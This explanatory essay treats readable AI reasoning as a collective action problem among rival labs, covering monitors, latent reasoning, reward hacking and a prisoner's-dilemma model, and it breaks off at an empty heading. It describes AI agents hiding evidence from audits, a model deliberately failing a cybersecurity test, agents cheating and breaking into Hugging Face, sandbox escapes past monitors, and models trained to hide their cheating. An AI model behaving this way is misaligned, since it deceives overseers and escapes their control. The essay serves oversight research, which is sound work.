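# Keeping AI reasoning readable across rival laboratories: a collective action problem

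## Readable reasoning as a property that rival laboratories share

Today's most capable AI models write out their working, sometimes many pages of it, before they answer a hard question or take an action. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Developers adopted it because it made models better at difficult problems, and it turned out to be useful for safety too, because people and other programs can check it for signs that a model is cheating, misleading its users or going beyond its instructions. Later models may not work this way. A developer can build or train a model so that less of its reasoning appears as text, and may gain speed or skill by doing so, while much of the added danger falls on people outside the company. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors each make that choice separately. Keeping reasoning readable is therefore a collective action problem,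 since every developer may prefer that all of them do it, but each still has a reason to stop.

### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers once through a fixed stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. A forward pass can involve a vast amount of arithmetic, but most of it happens in parallel. The number of layers limits how many steps can build on the result of the step before.

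The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, leaves one way around this limit. A result that the model reaches near the top of its stack of layers can return to the lower layers for more work only if the model writes it out as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next pass. Suppose that a proof takes 600 steps, each depending on the last, and that one pass has room for 100. The model then has to write down an intermediate result at least five times. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper in which researchers from rival laboratories asked developers to protect this property, makes the general point that any long enough series of dependent steps must go through the written text somewhere. The forecast *AI 2027* (quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*) compares the model to a person with short-term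 memory loss who can make progress on a mathematics problem only by constantly taking notes.

The architecture forces the model to write something, but not necessarily in English. Models mostly use ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and Korbak and colleagues treat this as a default that could change. They also distinguish a model's need to think out loud, which the architecture imposes on hard tasks, from its tendency to do so on tasks it could finish without writing out its reasoning. The tendency might disappear with further training, or if the model detects that its reasoning is being read. Nobody knows how much of the success in reading models' reasoning so far has come from need and how much from tendency.

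Older chatbots would reason step by step if a user asked, but training pushed that reasoning to look helpful and harmless, like the rest of their output. Developers train the newer reasoning models by reinforcement learning and can base the reward on the final result alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that a model trained this way has no direct incentive to hide a bad aim in its chain of thought, because nothing in training punishes it for writing one down.

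The alternative to written reasoning is latent reasoning, often called neuralese, which stays in the model's internal numbers. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* uses the term for complex reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's chain of thought. Every model does some latent reasoning, since nobody can directly read the computation in a forward pass, so designs differ in how much they do. A model that could feed its internal numbers back into itself for as long as a problem required would not need to write down any reasoning. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, records unresolved disagreement among its contributing experts about whether such designs will become dominant.

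### What a monitor does with the text

A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads what an AI agent writes and does and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. Companies, outside testers and governments already use monitors during training, testing and everyday operation, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

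An agent's chain of thought can reveal a motive that is not apparent from its actions. In a hypothetical case, a company asks the AI agent that maintains its servers to free some disk space. The agent deletes temporary files, compresses old backups and shortens the retention period for access logs from ninety days to seven. These steps are all routine, so a monitor that sees only the actions has little reason to raise an alarm. But the agent has written in its chain of thought: "The logs still show that I used the administrator's password. The audit is in ten days. If entries expire after seven, mine will be gone by then, and the change will pass as part of the cleanup." A monitor that reads this can stop the change before it takes effect.

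In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one language model to monitor another, OpenAI's o3-mini, for attempts to cheat on programming tasks. Reading the model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, did the job well. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a broader set of tests across 24 environments. Some planted a hint or made another change in the agent's surroundings, then tested whether a monitor could work out why the agent's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions and tested whether a monitor could identify which one the agent had taken. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought substantially outperformed monitors that saw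 only actions and final outputs.

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell, from a model's reasoning and actions, whether it is misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that it can be caught. This depends on both the agent and whoever is watching it, so monitorability increases when the monitor is cleverer or the agent's thoughts are easier to follow. The evidence can include actions and even internal numbers, as well as the chain of thought.

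### Readable text, faithful text and text that catches harm

Much of the argument about chains of thought goes wrong because people use evidence about one of these qualities to answer a question about another.

Readability is a property of the written reasoning alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits it into legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Text that has drifted into private shorthand is not legible, and even clear text lacks coverage if it skips the decisive step.

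Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. A model can pick up the answer from a hint in the question and then write a plausible derivation that played no part in reaching it, which makes the text readable but unfaithful. This can happen without any intent to deceive. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested models on grade-school mathematics, where readers can check each line, and found that they gave correct answers after invalid derivations even though they had no monitor to evade. Their accuracy collapsed on large problems, a sign that they needed the text there. But the text could still be incorrect, and a monitor that read all of it could have misunderstood how the model got its answer.

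*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out a chain of five conditions that must all hold for the text to be enough to catch harm. An early condition is that the text exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, and the last is that the monitor catches the harm. The last condition can fail even when nothing is wrong with the text, because the monitor is too weak or colludes with the agent. The essay *What is neuralese?* notes that a developer may also be too busy to attend to its monitors, and suggests that this happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

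An imperfect chain of thought can also be enough for a monitor. In the invented server case, the agent's account of how it compressed the backups could be entirely false, and the three sentences about the audit would still give the monitor what it needs. This is why Korbak and colleagues can concede that chains of thought are incomplete records and still want to keep them. But while an incriminating sentence is strong evidence of a problem, a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of safety, especially on tasks that the model could have done without writing out its reasoning. Results also vary by type of misbehaviour. OpenAI found its models fairly monitorable overall but very hard to monitor in one test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

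### Who gains when a model stays monitorable

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Clean air is the usual example. Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it. A related term, defection, means abandoning a practice for private advantage when everyone would gain from keeping it. A factory that switches off its filters to save money defects, and it free-rides on its neighbours' filters.

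Readable reasoning fits this description only in part, because the developer keeps much of its value. Engineers read the text to find out why a model failed, and they can discover that a test was broken, that the model had memorised the answers, or that it had found a loophole in its training rewards. A company wants to know these things for commercial reasons as much as for safety. Pachocki calls reading the chain of thought an extremely important tool for studying how OpenAI's models apply their training to new situations. A developer that loses this tool will have more trouble fixing its own products, and customers have little use for an agent that nobody can control.

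A laboratory can keep the reasoning text private. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users when it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says the main reason was to protect the text from pressure to make it presentable, and a secondary reason was to stop competitors from training on it. Rivals and the public therefore share mostly the consequences of readable reasoning.

The largest of these is a lower chance of serious accidents. The Hugging Face break-in is a small example of how one company's agents can harm another company, since OpenAI's agents broke in while trying to cheat on a test. Tech Brew reported that outside investigators then used the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, said that the team had relied on it heavily and that latent reasoning would have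 greatly undermined the inquiry. The findings benefited OpenAI, Hugging Face and everyone else who runs or faces similar agents.

Laboratories can also use one another's techniques for building and testing monitors, provided their models still write readable text. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies in 2025, it could include only outside models that gave access to their full reasoning, among them Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Readable reasoning probably also benefits public trust, though this is harder to measure. A legislator or a judge can read a sentence in which an agent plans to hide evidence of its actions, but would need an expert to interpret a chart of internal numbers. Winter (2026) makes the related legal argument in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Because the public rarely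 distinguishes between AI companies, a disaster at one would probably make people suspicious of all of them.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary written in September 2026 during the dispute over OpenAI's Astra model, describes monitorable reasoning as both a private and a public good, and infers that laboratories will by default sacrifice too much of it. The inference is sound as far as it goes. A developer that weighs only its own benefits, and not the benefits to everyone else, will keep some monitorability, perhaps a lot, but will give up the rest once the gain in performance exceeds what the readable text is worth to the company.

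### Whether the property deserves a joint effort

The case for keeping AI reasoning readable assumes that readable reasoning is valuable, which some researchers doubt. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that written rationales can mislead, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of how a model works. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both that paper and the July 2025 position paper. The two are compatible, since a rationale that explains a model's computation poorly can still help people notice problems.

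Tomek Korbak, the position paper's joint first author, thinks that critics overstate the problem. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), he said that researchers too often test faithfulness on easy tasks, where the model does not need its written reasoning and can produce it for show. On difficult tasks, he said, work by METR and Google DeepMind suggests that faithfulness rises. Later evidence has weakened this argument. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels at which an answer can depend on the reasoning text, and test the lowest three by intervening on that text. They found monitoring failures at all three, on realistic and hard prediction tasks.

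*Astra is hard to monitor* gives an intuitive reason why an agent's need for written notes might not be enough to reveal its plans. A revolutionary who needs a notebook but knows that the secret police will read it can still use it for train times without telling them anything useful. Similarly, an agent might need written notes for a harmful task without needing to write down the harmful part. The defenders' case therefore depends on the most important plans being too complicated to carry out unless the incriminating part is written down too. That seems plausible for long sabotage campaigns and much less so for a single bad decision.

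Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote during the Astra dispute that the chain of thought was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He thought the effort to protect it was worthwhile, but he did not want to make human legibility a principle, and he called coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early, especially without a replacement, and that there is a whole literature on measuring how far one can rely on it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Achiam that the chain of thought is fragile, but agreed with Shavit that this is no reason to break it early. Neel Nanda works on a different method at Google DeepMind, decoding the internals of models, but he called the chain of thought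 the best current tool and its loss a major tragedy.

How fragile readable reasoning is remains partly an empirical question. The most recent measurements, from UK AISI, show that several of the conditions it depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. But there is also evidence that monitorability can be improved after it declines. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) took three models whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor and trained them further, rewarding text that was informative about the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three. Because the causes of these models' faults were known, the result does not show that a developer could repair a frontier model after a gradual decline of unknown cause, but it is evidence against treating every loss as permanent.

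Another doubt is that agents will work too fast for their monitors to keep up. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a forecast that leading models will produce 10,000 tokens a second within a few years, far more than anyone could check. The commentary answers that no human reads the text in real time even now, and that an AI monitor can run as fast as the agent it watches. Speed does look like a smaller problem than the monitors' skill, on which OpenAI's findings are mixed. In its 2025 tests, monitors improved with more computing time, and improved faster when they could see the chain of thought. But by November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

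Defenders mostly accept that the check is temporary. According to the post that introduced the position paper, it is a medium-term measure that might not work for a superintelligent system, but the extra time is valuable because it allows more research on capable models and more practice with safety techniques while the task is still fairly easy. *What is neuralese?* compares the choice to hiring someone for a sensitive job. Interviews are an imperfect guide to a candidate's intentions, but an employer would not replace them with brain scans that cannot yet detect intent.

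This answers the argument for giving up on readable reasoning, but it does not quite answer Achiam, who objects to building a common strategy on it. Rivals take time to negotiate agreements, and one reached after the text had stopped being informative would have wasted effort and given false reassurance. The position paper warns that a firm promise to preserve chains of thought in their present form could rule out better methods, such as training models to reason in safer ways. roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee who sides with Achiam, suggests that the industry should instead preserve monitorability by whatever means. He predicts that tools for reading a model's internal numbers will match or beat the chain of thought within a year. Greenblatt does not expect such tools that soon, and adds that they could beat the chain of thought merely because it had lost nearly all its value.

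## How a developer loses readable reasoning and what it gains

A developer may give up readable reasoning on purpose, because a model that writes less can be cheaper or more capable. It may also lose readability by accident, through a fault in its training software or because its models have improved. Only a rule, an agreement or a cheaper alternative is likely to change a deliberate choice, but a developer that loses readability by accident mainly needs to find out in time.

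### What the text was worth to a monitor

A developer needs a baseline to notice a loss of monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, the technical paper behind the tests that OpenAI published in December 2025, provides one. It multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor catches by the share of harmless runs that it lets pass. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad runs and clears 95% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because models misbehave at different rates. If a model cheats in one run out of a hundred, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate but scores zero on this metric.

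In one test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it had advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and was then asked a cybersecurity question. In one run, it worked out how to fail and wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." In another, it gave a wrong answer, and the text did not show whether it was hiding what it knew or had made an honest mistake.

The monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, performed better when it saw only the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and final answers. It did better still with the full record, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Its performance with actions and final answers alone was middling, which gives an estimate of how well overseers could monitor models that stopped writing down their reasoning.

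More recent tests suggest that overseers who lost readable reasoning would have little else to rely on. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the UK institute's pre-release tests of AI models. In one experiment, agents tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The institute tested Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

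### Recurrent depth and other latent reasoning

A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) defines the effective depth of L layers run T times as L × T. If only some layers repeat, the effective depth is the number of layers that run once plus T times the number of looped ones. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, runs its 48 layers four times by default, for an effective depth of 192.

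Because the loops reuse the same parameters, the developer gets deeper computation without having to store a larger model, although each extra loop takes computing time. The model can also do more of a problem before it has to write anything. In the earlier example, a model with room for 100 steps in each pass had to write something down at least five times during a proof of 600 dependent steps. If it loops its whole stack four times, it has room for 400 steps in each pass and needs to stop to write only once, and with six loops it can finish the proof without stopping.

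*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which one written token stands for a series of consecutive steps, and the steps in between stay in the model's internal state. Raising the number of loops therefore removes reasoning from the text but not from the computation. The paper also notes that a model may find the hidden steps hard to learn, because ordinary pretraining rewards it for predicting the next token and gives it no guidance on those steps. It suggests, among other things, that developers treat the number of loops as an explicit budget for latent computation. Somebody at the company would have to set that budget, which makes recurrent depth the clearest case of a deliberate choice.

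Loops may make a model harder to monitor in practice, but this is less certain. Wang and colleagues ran two Ouro models at four, six and eight loops on eight kinds of question. For five of these, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and a monitor judged whether the chain of thought admitted to relying on it. In stress tests, the researchers also told the models to hide what had driven their answers. Under one of these instructions, the smaller model's monitorability fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight on logic puzzles, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. On the remaining five kinds of question, it stayed roughly level or showed no consistent trend.

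In one logic puzzle, the model had to match students to the chapters of a philosophy book. Its reasoning referred to the user's guess 22 times at four loops, six times at six loops and never at eight, though its final answer was the same each time. The deeper models were not just failing more often or writing less, since across all the stress tests the change in monitorability did not correlate significantly with the change in success rate or text length.

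A second comparison points the other way. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a model that runs its 22 layers twice, averaged 81% when nobody told it to hide anything, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 67% and 77%. The models also differ in training, so this comparison is noisier than the one within the Ouro family, and all of them are far smaller than frontier systems. Together, the results suggest that extra loops let a model leave more out when it has a reason to, but that looping alone does not make it do so.

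Other forms of latent reasoning replace written steps altogether, for a similar gain, so a monitor that reads text cannot see those steps. OpenAI's Astra is reportedly a looped model, and Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) described it on its release as more capable and better at avoiding monitoring. Wang and colleagues note that greater capability could also explain the change, since a better model has fewer mistakes to correct in writing.

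### Pressure for shorter reasoning

Every token of reasoning costs money and makes the user wait, so a developer has good reason to train its models to be brief. It can do this by reducing the reward for correct answers that took a long chain of thought. The model then learns to drop whatever does not help it get the answer, including information a monitor might have needed. Bakker and Anwar describe this as a mismatch of purposes, since training shapes the text to produce good answers, while the monitor uses it to predict how the model will behave.

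The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for brevity over 200 steps. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility, and the two ratings were combined using their geometric mean. On a set of difficult science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. It fell from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics and from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broad test of knowledge. These declines are modest, but an average can hide a few cases in which the chain of thought left out an important step.

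When a developer chooses to shorten a model's reasoning, it unintentionally makes the model harder to monitor. The developer sees the saving on its computing bill immediately, but notices the loss of monitorability only if it tests for it.

### Grading the reasoning, deliberately or by accident

A developer can also score the chain of thought itself, rewarding text it likes and penalising text it does not. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, penalising such sentences will make them disappear, leaving the developer with a model that looks better behaved and reasoning it can show to customers. A developer may also do this for safety. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers set up, discusses process supervision, which rewards a model for the individual steps of its work and not just the result. The brief says this might improve safety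 but might also require training on the chain of thought, and it leaves open whether the benefit could justify the loss of monitorability.

A model can earn this kind of reward by changing only what it writes. Bakker and Anwar showed this clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it to pass visible programming tests without triggering a monitor of its reasoning, then selected a version that often failed hidden tests and gave no sign of this in its text. The monitor caught 1.4% of that version's cheating. Guan and colleagues applied similar but simpler pressure to a model's reasoning and found that their tests could detect the damage, so a developer that looks for this problem has some chance of finding it.

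The same thing can happen by accident. Pachocki's essay for OpenAI explains that developers encourage good behaviour during reinforcement learning by having graders, usually other AI models, evaluate what the model does. If the software gives a grader the whole transcript when it should see only the actions, the reasoning starts to count towards the score. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training some of its models. After investigating, it concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agreed, and the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have raised about deploying those models.

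A developer gains nothing from an accident like this. It can prevent one by checking what its graders receive, and it has no competitive reason not to.

### Rewards that miss their target

Reinforcement learning can make a model's text diverge from its behaviour even when no grader reads the text. Complex tasks are hard to check automatically, so a developer that wants many of them has to accept some with faulty scoring. The model then learns to earn high scores on those tasks without doing what the developer intended, which is called reward hacking.

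Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested how a faulty reward affects a model's reasoning. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a correct reward and one with a reward that contradicted the purpose of the task. In a writing task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. In a judging task, the model compared two responses that people had rated as equally good, and the faulty reward favoured the response from Google's Gemini over that from Anthropic's Claude. In a programming task, the faulty reward went to solutions that passed only some of the tests.

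The models with faulty rewards hacked in 87% of runs, averaged over three base models and the three tasks, compared with 5% for the models with correct rewards. A monitor that read the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacking runs. Some models wrote three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. Nobody had trained these models to evade a monitor. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that a model reasons about its prompt, which doesn't describe the real reward, while training changes the answer regardless of the reasoning.

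The faulty rewards in this experiment were wrong every time, whereas a commercial developer's rewards would be wrong only in some tasks. The study is therefore better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large its effect usually is. Unverbalised reward hacks, which the model's reasoning does not mention, have also appeared in a frontier model. They rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in the training-run analysis in Google DeepMind's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Faulty rewards are not the only possible cause of this rise, because a model that becomes more capable during training may also need to write less.

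These results seem to conflict with an earlier finding by Guan and colleagues that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models of 2025. Both findings can hold if the damage depends on how many of the rewards are wrong and on whether the evaluations cover the particular hacks the model learned from them. Either way, a developer should want to fix this side effect for its own benefit, since a model that has learned to satisfy bad tests will write bad software.

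### Plain scaling

Some of the loss comes from improving the models. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on a large body of text but has not yet had the later training that turns it into a reasoning model or an assistant. Developers judge it partly by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and much of the work of pretraining is reducing it.

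In its November 2026 study, OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model performs without writing out any reasoning, and CoT controllability is how far it can change the form or content of its written reasoning when told to. Lower perplexity and some architecture changes improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect. A model that is able to work without written reasoning, or to disguise it, may not do so in practice.

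The link with perplexity appears to be general. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lowering perplexity consistently raises no-CoT capability, and that architectural changes can add to the effect. draganover asks every frontier laboratory to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

The UK institute's tests show how quickly no-CoT capability can rise. Without writing out any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that the institute estimates would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among models it had tested was about six minutes, 凤凰网科技 reported. Because Astra reportedly also has a looped architecture, this comparison cannot show how much of the jump came from scale.

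The evidence on controllability has shifted during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on tests of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to write only in lower case. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but reinforcement learning seemed to help monitors by making reasoning less controllable. One small open model lost more than nine-tenths of its controllability during training on mathematics.

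By November OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is that the effect depends on what the training rewards. Mathematics problems don't reward a model for obeying instructions about style, but the wider mix of tasks that a commercial developer uses may well do so. If so, the developer has some control over the outcome. The UK institute also found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Its tests gave the models explicit instructions, and the institute has no figures on how common this behaviour is in ordinary use.

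Chains of thought become less informative as a side effect of scaling, but no developer is likely to stop building better base models to prevent that. A developer can still choose which of its models to use for a given job and how long to let that model reason, though those choices have drawbacks.

### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is what a developer gives up in performance or money by keeping its models monitorable. Guan and colleagues use the term for a choice developers already have, between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that can perform about as well by reasoning at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor because more of its work appears in the text, but it uses more computing overall.

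Suppose two companies sell the same automated coding service for $1.50 a task, and the first company's model uses $1.00 of computing on each one. The second company keeps its model monitorable and needs 20% more computing to match its rival's score, so it spends $1.20. The tax is 20 cents a task, or $200 million a year at a billion tasks. This leaves the second company with a gross profit of $300 million, 40% less than its rival's $500 million, and the proportion lost would be higher in a business with thinner margins. The company could avoid the extra computing cost by accepting a lower score, but the tax would then take the form of lost customers.

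The example leaves out what readable reasoning is worth to the company itself. That value is harder to put in a budget than a computing bill, so the tax probably looks larger to managers than it is.

The size of the tax also depends on which loss the developer is trying to avoid. Keeping reasoning out of the graders' view takes a little engineering time. Correcting a faulty reward may be a net gain, because it improves the product. Longer reasoning costs money on every task. Forgoing recurrent depth could impose the largest tax if rivals adopt it and it works as well as its supporters hope, since the developer would then have to find the same performance somewhere else. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes a mild version of this choice, in which a developer turns down a change to its algorithm that would make the model slightly more capable and its chain of thought much less legible.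 Few would object to that decision. The brief does not say what a developer should do when the gain in capability is large.

### Ways to lower the tax

The most direct evidence that the tax can fall comes from the extra stage of training with which Bakker and Anwar improved monitorability after it had declined. For each prompt the model writes several chains of thought, each with its own answer, and the reward for one of these pairs is:

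(1 ÷ length of the answer) × [log of the answer's probability given its own reasoning − log of its average probability across all the chains of thought for that prompt]

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after another, the average across the two is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.47. If the answer is equally likely after either chain of thought, the reward is zero, because reading the reasoning doesn't help an observer predict what the model will do. Training concentrates on the less informative chains of thought so that the model cannot score well by improving those that were already clear.

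A model could game this reward by inventing a private code in which, say, an odd turn of phrase signalled a particular answer. Bakker and Anwar therefore penalise changes to the answers that follow from a given text, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings. The method also uses no monitor or labelled examples of bad behaviour, as they stress in their summary, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

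They applied the method to the version of GPT-OSS-120B they had trained to be brief. On the science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while preserving 80% of the token savings. It was less effective on material unlike the questions used for this training, recovering 42% on the test of general knowledge and 24% on competition mathematics, where the model also lost more than a quarter of its token savings. In the example of the two coding companies, suppose the rival's entire 20-cent advantage comes from shorter reasoning. If the science-question results held, the second company could adopt the same short reasoning and then recover more than half of the lost monitorability for about 4 cents a task.

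The small model that had learned to hide its cheating was a harder case. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4% of its hacks, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty for changing the meaning of the text, the monitor caught 54.5% of the hacks but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the honest runs. Training the model only to write reasoning of about the same length brought the catch rate to just 3.9%, so the improvement had little to do with length. The monitor still missed more than six in ten hacks after the new training, so a developer could not rely on it alone.

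Yan and Hewitt tried a different remedy for models trained on faulty rewards. They collected examples of the model's work that had earned high and low scores, asked a language model to guess what the scoring actually favoured, and put that guess into the prompt during training. The models then began to write about the real reward. In its reasoning on a programming task, one wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, though the developer must still stop the hacking. The developer does not need to know beforehand what is wrong with the reward, which matters because a developer that knew would fix it.

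Guan and colleagues found an aid that takes fewer resources and involves no training. They asked the model follow-up questions after it had finished and gave the monitor the reasoning it wrote in reply. This substantially improved monitorability in many of their environments. A developer could limit the extra computing by asking such questions only about the most important runs. Guan and colleagues describe the finding as preliminary, and the questions would give a deceptive model a second chance to conceal something.

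All these repairs act on a model's tendency to write out its reasoning. Bakker and Anwar's three damaged models had lost monitorability through training for brevity, pressure from a monitor and fine-tuning on synthetic documents, so their results are little guide to a loss that comes from recurrent depth. The same training could presumably teach a looped model to write down more of its reasoning, but the model still wouldn't need to do so, and a later round of training for speed could remove the tendency again.

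## When rivals' separate choices destroy the property

A laboratory deciding whether to accept the monitorability tax has to guess what its competitors will do, because customers can leave for a rival that does not accept it. An older definition of a collective action problem requires that each party benefit from defecting regardless of what the others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, require only that each party benefit from defecting given what it expects the others to do. For chains of thought, this matters because reassurance about rivals can keep reasoning readable only if a laboratory's incentive to defect depends on what it expects those rivals to do.

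### An invented example with four laboratories

Suppose, for illustration, that four laboratories of equal size all keep their models' reasoning readable, and that any of them can stop. A laboratory that stops takes 10 units of business from the other three in equal parts, because its model becomes cheaper or better. It loses 4 units because its engineers can no longer read the reasoning to find out why a model failed. Its model also adds 3 units of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability) to every laboratory, itself included, through accidents, lawsuits and public distrust of AI. These amounts recur every period and are measured from a baseline of zero, which is each laboratory's position when all four keep their reasoning readable.

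A laboratory that drops alone ends up with 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. Each of the others loses 3.3 in business and 3 in harm, a total of 6.3. Each bears those losses whether or not it then drops too, so dropping still leaves it 3 better off than keeping.

| Other laboratories that have dropped | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from dropping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −6.3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | −12.7 | −9.7 |
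| 3 | −19 | −16 |

If all four follow this reasoning, each wins 10 units of business and loses 10. Each also loses 4 in debugging and 12 in harm from the four models, so it ends at −16 instead of 0.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which every player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if nobody defected. The name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would serve less time if both stayed silent. Trust doesn't solve the problem, because a laboratory that is certain its rivals will keep their reasoning readable still gains 3 by dropping its own. A signed statement about the value of readable reasoning wouldn't help much either, since all four laboratories could believe every word of it and still drop readable reasoning.

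Pachocki describes a similar dilemma in the automation of AI research. OpenAI directs its work towards self-improving AI because he believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But he does not think greatly accelerating such research is the right collective action for the field.

The example counts only the laboratories' interests, and a dilemma for companies can be good for everyone else. Askell and colleagues point to price wars, which hurt sellers and help their customers. The customers who switch in the example presumably get something better or cheaper too. Unlike a price war, however, the laboratories' dilemma can harm people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the owners of computers that an unmonitored agent breaks into. Helping the laboratories escape their dilemma is justified only if that harm is larger than the customers' gain.

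### Changing the private value of monitoring

If the readable text is instead worth 8 units to a laboratory's own engineers, and the other figures stay the same, dropping it brings the laboratory 10 − 8 − 3 = −1. Each laboratory therefore keeps its reasoning readable whatever its rivals do, and they have no dilemma to negotiate over. With these figures for business and harm, this holds whenever the text is worth more than 7 units to the laboratory's engineers.

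The private value of readable text may be rising. Pachocki expects general AI progress to be increasingly limited by how much developers trust their monitoring, and a company in that position would damage its own research by dropping readable text. But the commercial gain from dropping it may be rising too. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes an architecture that could make models more efficient at a time when customers are complaining about cost. The answer also depends on who inside a company makes the comparison, since engineers who debug models will value the text more than a sales department does.

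### Changing when the harm arrives

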